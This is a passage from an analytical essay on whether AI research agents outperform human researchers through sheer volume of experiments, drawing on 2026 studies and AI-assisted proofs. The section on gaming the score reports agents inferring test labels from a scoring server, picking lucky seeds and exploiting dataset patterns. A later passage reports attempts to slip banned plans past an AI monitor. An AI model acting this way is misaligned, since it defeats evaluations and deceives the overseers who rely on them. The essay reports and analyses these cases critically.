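That lead disappeared on more realistic data. During the search, programs were scored with a quick test on 15 synthetic datasets. On 53 real ones, the best program from any loop scored 0.877 and the best from a fresh attempt scored 0.876. Smith concludes that loops are more reliable at extracting what a model already knows but don't go beyond it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because both programs were picked by their scores on the real data. The best fresh attempt had only a middling score on the quick test, so a searcher using that test would not have chosen it. The near-tie shows that both methods could produce a good program, but not which method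 would have led a searcher to choose one.

The study has other limits. Smith worked alone, and the controlled comparison covers one task and one model, GLM-4.7. Ten runs per version were too few to detect most differences between versions. The count of seven depends on which of two sets of fresh attempts is used as the benchmark, and only the minimal loop clearly beat both. Smith had registered a prediction that removing components would not help, so the finding that simpler versions did better is exploratory.

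The fresh attempts involved reasoning too. Each one used about a million tokens, roughly 200 times as many as an independent attempt in the token study by Oved and colleagues, so the agent could plan, write and correct a good deal before submitting anything. Smith's comparison mostly tests whether agents benefit from remembering earlier attempts, and provides little evidence about whether they benefit from thinking.

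### Tuning a small language model

In the autoresearch loop, created by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly revises the code that trains a small language model. After each revision, the model trains for five minutes, and the agent keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better than before. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) points out that the agent can add dimensions to the search space by writing new mechanisms into the program, rather than only adjusting a fixed list of settings.

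*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine search methods on this task. Each method ran three times, with 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor per run. Eight of the methods could change only 14 settings, such as learning rates and the number of layers. Some of these eight used no language model, including TPE, which estimates which settings are more common among good results than among bad ones, and CMA-ES, which samples configurations from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the better ones. The ninth was Karpathy's original method, in which the agent may rewrite the whole training program.

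| Method | What it could change | Average best score (bits per byte, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Whole program | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole program | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 |
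| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

Every search started from a score of about 0.991. Inside the fixed space, the language-model agent did worse than random search because it settled early on a small region and made tiny changes there. Two versions of another language-model method explored much more widely, but their configurations often ran out of memory. This happened to 48 percent of configurations in the version where the model could see its earlier failures, which it still kept repeating, and to 61 percent in the version that hid them. The rate was about the same for random search, but only 11 percent for TPE.

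These findings suggest that language models track past results poorly, but they don't support blind sampling, since random search also did poorly. The best methods without a language model learned from every trial using statistics instead of written reasoning.

The agent did much better when it could edit the whole program. With Claude Opus 4.6, it was effectively tied with TPE, given how much the three repeats varied. A larger search space helps only if the model can propose worthwhile changes within it. A very small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, couldn't use the extra freedom and ended up almost where it had started.

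The best results came from a hybrid in which CMA-ES ran the search and a language model could replace its suggestion in about 30 percent of trials. In one case, CMA-ES suggested processing the training data in batches of 61, and the language model changed this to 64, which suits the hardware better. The language model also chose a more memory-efficient way for the network to read its text. CMA-ES has no such knowledge built in. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80 percent of the trials, the hybrid's score worsened to 0.9902.

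Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, studied the same kind of problem on eight tabular datasets. Their language-model search began by testing a default configuration that a person had chosen, before it consulted the model. That first trial reached 88.7 percent accuracy, compared with 83.7 percent for the first trial of random search. The model's own suggestions then added 0.4 percentage points in cross-validation, which guided the search, and nothing on held-out data.

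When Rodrigues and colleagues gave random search the same default as the adviser, the adviser led by 0.2 points after two trials. It had lost that lead by the fifth trial and was 0.37 points behind by the twelfth. On one dataset, the adviser, which used Claude Haiku, stayed at about 73 percent while random search reached 82 percent. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max, also reached 82 percent on that dataset, so not all language models get stuck near the default.

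### Do agents do more than tune?

Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that AI research agents gain more from reasoning. Two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on a system Li had built, with the goal of detecting collisions in dashcam video. The agents could combine different image and video models with different networks for following events over time, and choose the training settings. This gave 108,000 possible combinations, not counting the settings that vary continuously.

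In Li's analysis of experiments run after the last major bug fix, the choice of architecture accounted for 94 percent of the variation in scores. The figure falls to 50 percent when each architecture has the same number of experiments. Both figures show that architecture matters in this search space, but not that the agents were good at choosing one. Li confirmed the importance of architecture on a second collision dataset, but those 31 experiments used random configurations and no agents.

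A comparison with random search is more relevant. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 and random search's was 0.965. But Li started counting the agents' experiments after the bug fixes. By then, the agents had been working for weeks and had found that V-JEPA 2, a model trained on video, worked best. Random search started without that knowledge and had six models to choose from, so it would have used V-JEPA 2 in only about eight of its 50 trials.

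Li also shuffled the agents' later experiments into random order. The best of the first 50 then averaged 0.988, slightly higher than the agents' result in the actual order. The advantage at that stage therefore came from the agents' pool of good proposals, with no sign that learning from one experiment to the next added to it. Earlier learning may well have improved that pool, though, since results from the first weeks had led the agents to V-JEPA 2.

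Li's conclusion appears to contradict that of Ferreira and colleagues, but much of the difference comes from their search spaces. Ferreira and colleagues searched over 14 settings of a training program that already worked, and most of these were numbers, which statistical optimisers handle well. Li's agents had to choose between kinds of model, where it helps to know that a model trained on video is likely to suit a video task. The results on Karpathy's loop support this explanation, because the agent improved as soon as it could change more than the 14 settings.

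But Li never tested whether a statistical optimiser would have done as well in the larger space, because TPE could pick only from configurations that the agents had already proposed. The two studies also used different models. The difference in search space is still the most likely explanation for the disagreement, but nobody has yet run both kinds of search from scratch in both kinds of space.

### Which of the expert's jobs did sampling replace?

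Repeated sampling worked best as a substitute for an expert's judgment about what to try next. On many of these tasks, independent attempts or very simple loops did about as well as systems that carefully selected earlier work or wrote out hypotheses. The exceptions were problems where a long series of small improvements helps and problems where programs rarely run on the first try.

Language models also took over writing the candidates. A trained model has learned from an enormous amount of human work, so even its independent attempts contain a good deal of expertise, and the volume of attempts isn't making up for ignorance. Random search, which has no such expertise, did badly on Karpathy's task with the same training budget. Smith's DNA algorithm combined some new ideas with two techniques that specialists have used for decades, and the agents could also look up standard methods on the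 web. Smith describes the whole process as "sampling, selection, and remixing".

Even many attempts can fall short when a model doesn't use the relevant expertise in them. One of the nine mathematical problems asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Mathematicians had reached 592 before AlphaEvolve raised the record to 593. With a budget of $20 each, both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Gideoni and colleagues note that the models tended to build an arrangement from scratch, at least at first, instead of extending a known one.

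People still defined the search spaces. They reformulated the inequality, chose the default configuration for the tabular datasets and set the allowed ranges for Karpathy's 14 settings. The main exception was the agent that had access to the whole training program, but Karpathy had still fixed the data, the five-minute limit and the scoring measure.

People also had to build and repair the tests. Smith's first search had 49 consecutive runs without an improvement. The synthetic benchmark didn't match real performance well enough, and a fault was deleting the detailed results before the agent could read them. After Smith fixed both problems and rewrote the agent's instructions, the next 11 experiments produced two large improvements. In Li's project, one bug caused 8,730 experiments to be scored on contaminated test data, and others silently dropped parts of the configurations the agents requested.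 The agents repaired most crashes, but these faults caused no crashes, and people had to find them.

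## Have AI agents beaten human researchers by running more experiments?

AI agents outscored human researchers in both of Anthropic's 2026 studies of automated alignment research, and both times they made far more attempts than the people did. The extra attempts probably explain a good part of the lead, although we can't tell exactly how much from either study. But the best model has also moved ahead of people on a newer benchmark that gives both the same computing time for experiments, so the number of attempts can't be the whole explanation.

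### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the April study, Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model has to train a stronger one. It stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels the training examples and gets many of them wrong. If the strong model learns to copy those labels, it will be no better than the weak model. The agents had to find a training method that makes the strong model better than the weak one without using any labels known to be correct.

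The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (A − A_weak) / (A_strong − A_weak)

Here A is the strong model's accuracy after training with the new method, A_weak is the teacher's accuracy, and A_strong is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct labels, a method that gets it to 75 percent has a PGR of 0.75.

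The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Both were small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They could devise methods, train the student, share code and findings, and send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000 in model use and computing.

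### Were the efforts comparable?

The human and agent efforts were closer in cost than in hours. Wen and colleagues don't give a cost for the human work, but Anthropic paid researchers $150 an hour in its August study. At that rate, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, not counting computing. The agents worked about seven times as many hours for a similar sum.

The comparison was uneven, though, because the human researchers tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones and combine them. The researchers were also setting a baseline for their own system, so they had less incentive to score well than if they had been trying to win. Nobody has run a fairer contest that gives outside researchers the same freedom and the same scoring server as the agents.

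The 0.97 is also somewhat inflated. The agents could query the test without limit, so it wasn't strictly held out, and Wen and colleagues concede that it worked more like a validation set. The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate true performance, an effect known as the winner's curse. But noise alone couldn't plausibly lift a score from 0.23 to 0.97, so most of the improvement on this dataset is probably real.

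### How much of the lead came from volume?

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. Each agent on one team got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data or using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. The agents on the other team got no directions and soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Anthropic reports that the undirected team still reached almost three times the human score, or a little below 0.7. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score.

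More than half of the agents' lead over the human researchers therefore came without any human direction. Most of the rest seems to have come from nine vague hints that can't have taken long to write. The exact split is uncertain because there was only one team in each condition. It makes sense that the hints helped, since extra tries add little when they are all similar.

More detailed guidance hurt the agents' progress. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out, progress was much worse. The ideas were concentrated in a few directions, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. A fixed workflow, from proposal to plan to code to full training run, also held the agents back. Without one, they tended to test an idea's premise with a small experiment before starting a full run.

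Wen and colleagues also report that agents do better when they diagnose their failures than when an evolutionary search picks and mutates ideas by score alone. If a method fails because the updates to the model grow out of control during training, an evolutionary search may abandon the whole direction because of the bad score, while an agent can read the training log, change the settings and run the method again. The claim is plausible, but it comes from development logs, with no figures and no test at full scale. That is weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons of code evolution, where simple methods often did as well as elaborate ones.

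### Transfer to other data and larger models

The researchers tested whether two of the best methods worked elsewhere by applying them to mathematics and coding, where the student has to judge whether a solution is correct. They allowed changes to settings but not to the methods. The top method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which are much poorer for code.

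These scores are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents developed both methods on other data. They suggest that the winning method is a real advance, at least for small models, and that a method's high score on one dataset poorly predicts how well it will generalize.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it had scored 0.78 in the original search, so it is unknown how the 0.97 method would do at that scale. The researchers suspect that the weak result was partly their own fault, because they elicited the model's own preferences very crudely, by asking for a single letter.

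### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found four ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of them.

- They exploited patterns in the datasets. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. For coding, the researchers had mixed solutions from several AI models so that writing style wouldn't give the answer away. An agent grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups tended to be correct.
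- They picked lucky random seeds. A seed sets the random choices in a training run, so the same method gives slightly different results with different seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.
- They inferred test labels from the scoring server. An agent changed its answer on one test example, left all the others alone and resubmitted. If the PGR rose, the new answer was right, and if it fell, the old one was. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.
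- They ran the code. Instead of learning from the teacher which programs were correct, agents wrote tests for the programs, ran them and read off the answers.

Running a program is normally a sensible way to find out whether it works. It counted as cheating in this study because the problem stands in for cases where no such check exists.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers also confined the main search to the chat data, which was harder to game, and kept mathematics and coding for the transfer tests. They had included test examples that differed from the training data, such as harder coding problems, but the same patterns held there, so these examples didn't expose the dataset shortcuts. They recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

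Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. A limit that strict would also remove most of the feedback that makes a long search worthwhile. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same tricks reappeared. This isn't surprising, since inferring a label takes only one extra submission and running the code takes none.

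### Ten faults and 28 researchers

The August study by Chen and colleagues was broader and harder to game. Each team of five agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix one of ten faults in a small open model, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception or giving in to jailbreaks. Each training method could run for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and each team had up to 48 hours. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't infer labels one at a time.

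For each fault, the researchers used three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method closed on each. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. The top methods also beat the original model on a held-out benchmark for every fault, and nearly always in Petri, an automated audit in which another AI model generates conversations to provoke bad behaviour. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, but the improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark.

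The check for side effects was weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged general abilities, but their tests could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. On an instruction-following benchmark, the chosen method scored below the original model for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Noise alone would produce ten drops out of ten only about once in a thousand times, so the methods probably reduced the models' ability to follow instructions somewhat.

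For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours, and the team then implemented their ideas faithfully. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

In the headline result, on deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human proposals closed 20 percent. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages the proposals of six people. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed well over half of the gap.

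The people also had no chance to see their scores and revise. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and improved every benchmark, and a round or two of feedback might have fixed some of them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods. If the quality of the agents' methods and the human ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 methods would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of four human ideas about 1.0, so the agents would usually win just by trying more methods. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

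The agents still appear cheaper than a researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each cost at most about $130 in model time, not counting graphics processors, while a researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. An organisation with a trustworthy benchmark would get more for its money from the agents, even if researchers had better ideas.

### How narrow the proposals were

The agents proposed many methods, but of only a few kinds. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

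Having a narrow range of ideas did less harm here than in April. Scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly, and starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't help. One explanation is that the literature already contained good methods for these faults, and every agent had read a survey of it, so refining a known method worked well. Most of the known methods for weak-to-strong supervision scored only about 0.2, so the agents had to look beyond them.

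In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, and the benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The human ideas had novelty ratings of 36 and 41, so the experts were no more original than the agents by this measure. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

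Cheating was less of a problem than in April. Of the 39 flagged methods, 26 relied on lucky reruns, ten copied the format of a benchmark in their training data, and eight involved an attempt to get a banned plan past the reviewer, with some methods doing more than one of these. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The monitor was itself a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which Anthropic warns future models might not do.

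### A test on a frontier model

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method, and it had to address all ten faults at once. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65 percent in the Petri audit, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent.

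This went much better than the April attempt on Sonnet 4, probably because the agents searched on the large model itself. In April, the researchers had carried over a method from small models, and had warned that such methods might not suit large ones. But the 65 percent is the best of more than 50 results on the same audit the search was optimising, and there was no held-out test. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and the released model's training had to do much more than fix these ten faults. The result is impressive for so little data, but it doesn't mean that 2,400 examples could replace the full process.

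### Judging ideas without running them

In both studies, the agents could try an idea to see whether it worked. Models cannot do this on the TASTE benchmark, where they choose between written proposals. The best model matched experts' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other experts.

Baig and colleagues had four researchers score each set of proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, to get labels the researchers could agree on. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so guessing would score within about ten points of 50 percent nearly all the time. As a result, even the best model, Claude Fable 5, was only just distinguishable from chance. They found no clear sign that any other frontier model did better than guessing.

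Being good at other tasks doesn't seem to give a model this kind of judgment. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents, yet both scored near chance.

The benchmark may not reveal much about taste. Fable 5 reached 69 percent on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how well each proposal answered it. A reader of Baig and colleagues on LessWrong estimated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had made enough effort to form a considered opinion.

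Two benchmarks from November 2026 also find weaknesses in how AI systems choose research, but the weaknesses differ. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers people published in four areas of computer science. The agents were better at finding a field's broad directions than at turning them into the specific approaches researchers went on to use. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report nearly the reverse for political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. The difference may be partly due to scoring, because *IdeaTaste* rewards resemblance to what people did, so a good idea that nobody else had would count as a miss.

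The agents could have succeeded in Anthropic's studies even if they judged proposals poorly, because training runs were short enough for them to test ideas instead of choosing between them.

### Giving both sides the same budget

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, ran a more even contest in 2024. Its benchmark, RE-Bench, gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents got something working quickly, but extra time helped people more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this pattern in METR's earlier tests, in which agents did well on small, cheap tasks and fell behind as budgets grew.

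Most of the money spent on agents also went to runs that fell short. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) analyses 24,008 agent runs from METR's data. On RE-Bench tasks, 73 percent of the runs ended below the reference score. Across all tasks, such runs accounted for 90 percent of the cost. A price comparison between agents and people should include the cost of those runs.

METR (2026) has since proposed a measure that does this. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents, counting wages, model use and computing. METR illustrated it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR also reports that AI agents had begun to set records in the contest, with four recent ones by April.

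The agents' records may have taken less insight than the human ones. *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D* describes the agents' contributions to the speedrun as shallow, while some of the human records introduced new mechanisms for the network. It gives a similar example from another benchmark, where an agent made a program 142 times faster by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard mathematical library. That change is useful, but most experienced programmers would know to try it.

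*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether agents need more experiments to beat human researchers. It gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems, with a limit of 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The person or model being tested only chose the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, and it was the same agent for everyone.

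The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically matched the expert in less than half the computing time. Selection favoured the humans, because the expert result for each problem was the best of at least two people's attempts, while the model's was an average over six runs. The model's win is therefore hard to attribute to a bigger experimental budget or one lucky run.

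The models could think for as long as they liked between experiments, which may have helped. Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. It then needed about 1.4 times less computing to reach the same scores, although the uncertainty range included no benefit. Even with all that thinking, a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so about 32 runs of the model would cost as much as one expert attempt.

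Models' speed at reaching a given result has improved faster than the quality of their final results. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months. But models have become better at making progress late in long runs. With the recent Claude Fable 5.1, 43 percent of runs still found an improvement after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 21 percent for GPT-5.

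The experts remained better at telling a real improvement from noise. In the strongest human runs among the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Skipping these repeats would do more damage in a larger search, because there are more lucky scores to choose from.

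Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI model check 540 of the models' final submissions against the literature, along with about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. None contained a major component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Most people and most of the stronger models combined known techniques, so where experts had an advantage on problems like these, it didn't come from inventing new ones.

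The models did worse without a clear score. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, and the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts could see the score. In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly.

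## Which research fields does this favour for early automation?

The models in *TasteVal* seemed to do worse when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score. A trustworthy score is one of six conditions that affect how much a field can gain from running many trials. Someone could measure all six, at least roughly, before automating anything.

Cost per trial includes any human time spent judging the result. Delay matters separately, because it limits how often a searcher can learn from a failure. A five-minute test allows 288 rounds a day, while a year-long test allows perhaps 40 in a career.

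Next comes the verifier's predictive validity. In the bell-curve model, a field where it is 0.2 keeps only a fifth of the apparent gain.

Running many trials helps most when successes are too rare for an expert to hit reliably but common enough to find within the budget, and when the best successes are worth far more than the rest. If one try in a million works, you need about 693,000 tries for an even chance of at least one success. That would cost about $693,000 at $1 per try, the size of a large grant, and $693 million at $1,000 per try.

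The last three conditions are simpler. A field is easier to automate if trials can run at the same time instead of queuing for scarce machines or patients. It also helps if someone can define the search space, so that a program can generate any candidate in a form the verifier accepts. A protein of 100 amino acids, for example, is a string with 20 options at each position, but nobody has a comparable way to list the possible theories of justice. Finally, it helps if failed trials don't hurt anyone.

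The table scores each condition from 0 (bad for volume) to 3 (good). The scores are rough judgments.

| Kind of work | Cost and delay | Validity of verifier | Rarity and size of successes | Parallel trials | Search space | Harmless failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Code and algorithm optimisation | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine-learning experiments | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
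| Protein and materials design | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Clinical research | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Conceptual or policy research | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The rows are ordered by how much running more trials should help each field, from most to least. A field's lowest score matters more than its total, because a million fast and harmless trials achieve nothing if the test is worthless. Mathematics and code have equal totals, but mathematics ranks higher because its verifier is better.

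Clinical research scores 3 for validity because its trials measure whether patients get better, which is what people want to know. But each trial is slow and expensive, and a failure can injure someone. In protein design, a laboratory can test binding more quickly, but drug companies have found that binding to a target is a poor guide to curing a disease. Conceptual and policy research takes little effort to write but a long time to judge, and expert judges often disagree.

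The ordering reflects where many attempts can replace expertise. A skilled model might still do good work in a low-ranking field on its first try. So when an AI system succeeds, it matters whether the success came from the number of attempts, the model's skill or the people directing it. Several results from the second half of 2026 allow a partial test.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

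OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they don't. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They sent 2.7 million messages, wrote about 130 billion tokens and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

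OpenAI executives put the cost of this work in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, enough to employ a researcher at $150 an hour for more than 20 years.

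The agents in a group shared their findings, so their work was closer to that of one enormous team than to a brute-force search with 10,000 independent tries. People also steered them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes them as "autonomous AI agents under their direction", and OpenAI's account supports both the autonomy and the human direction.

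OpenAI had also given its agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that solutions to these equations can blow up even with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The staff encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and fed these back as new prompts. Partway through, they switched to a newer version of the model.

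The Euler proof is the best evidence for the model's skill, because it took only about 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes proof may have taken as many as 880,000. The extra agent-hours may explain the success on the harder problem, but so may the Euler proof, the shared insights or the newer model. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to give 100 agents the same hints and model and see how far they got, but it reports no such run.

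Some of the direction may have come from outside the company. OpenAI says it started after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before it sent the decisive prompt. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, though it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour was useful, because news that someone has solved a problem raises the odds that a search will succeed, and deciding which problems are ready to be solved is normally a large part of a senior researcher's job.

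### Two attempts on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of a particular function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's models worked on the hypothesis twice in 2026, with very different amounts of human guidance.

In the earlier attempt, a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at a proof. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. If the ideas were independent and equally likely to work, 650 failures would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that each had less than about a 0.5 percent chance of success. Asked to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but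 they raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent.

By Anthropic's count, two of the 60 copies developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The 60 long efforts led to a success after 650 quick ideas had failed, which suggests that depth mattered more than numbers. However, the success was on an easier problem, so the comparison somewhat favours the long efforts. Volume also seems to have helped, since half the copies produced nothing usable. The two sessions used 31 million tokens in total, about one four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total.

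Human direction during the search was mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". But Claude drew heavily on published work, combining recent papers by four mathematicians with one from 2000 by Enrico Bombieri. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from approaches like these to the hypothesis itself.

Alpöge and Claude produced the full proof in November, using an argument descended from earlier work by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which gives the human a much larger role. Alpöge saw that two ideas from a simpler setting might combine, and guided Claude to the analogous situation in the real problem. After that, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced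 a related result, to November 16.

Direction clearly mattered at the start and the model's skill at the end, but it is unclear whether expert guidance achieved in six weeks what encouragement could not. OpenAI's October result was not available in August, and the model may have improved in between. The effect of volume is even harder to assess, because the account does not include the number of agents or failed attempts.

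Making many attempts was useful only with a way to check the output. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker also found no errors. Rubinstein finished these checks the day after the announcement. Without them, people would have had to judge the proof by reading it, and Anthropic notes that understanding a new result well enough to trust it can take months or years.

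People still had to confirm that the theorems stated in Lean match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding the proof is also taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on 13 hypotheses it didn't prove.

That delay would bother Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University. After an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, he said "You want to learn something from the answer", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. If the aim is understanding, even a perfect proof checker is only a proxy for it, and mathematics should score below 3 for validity.

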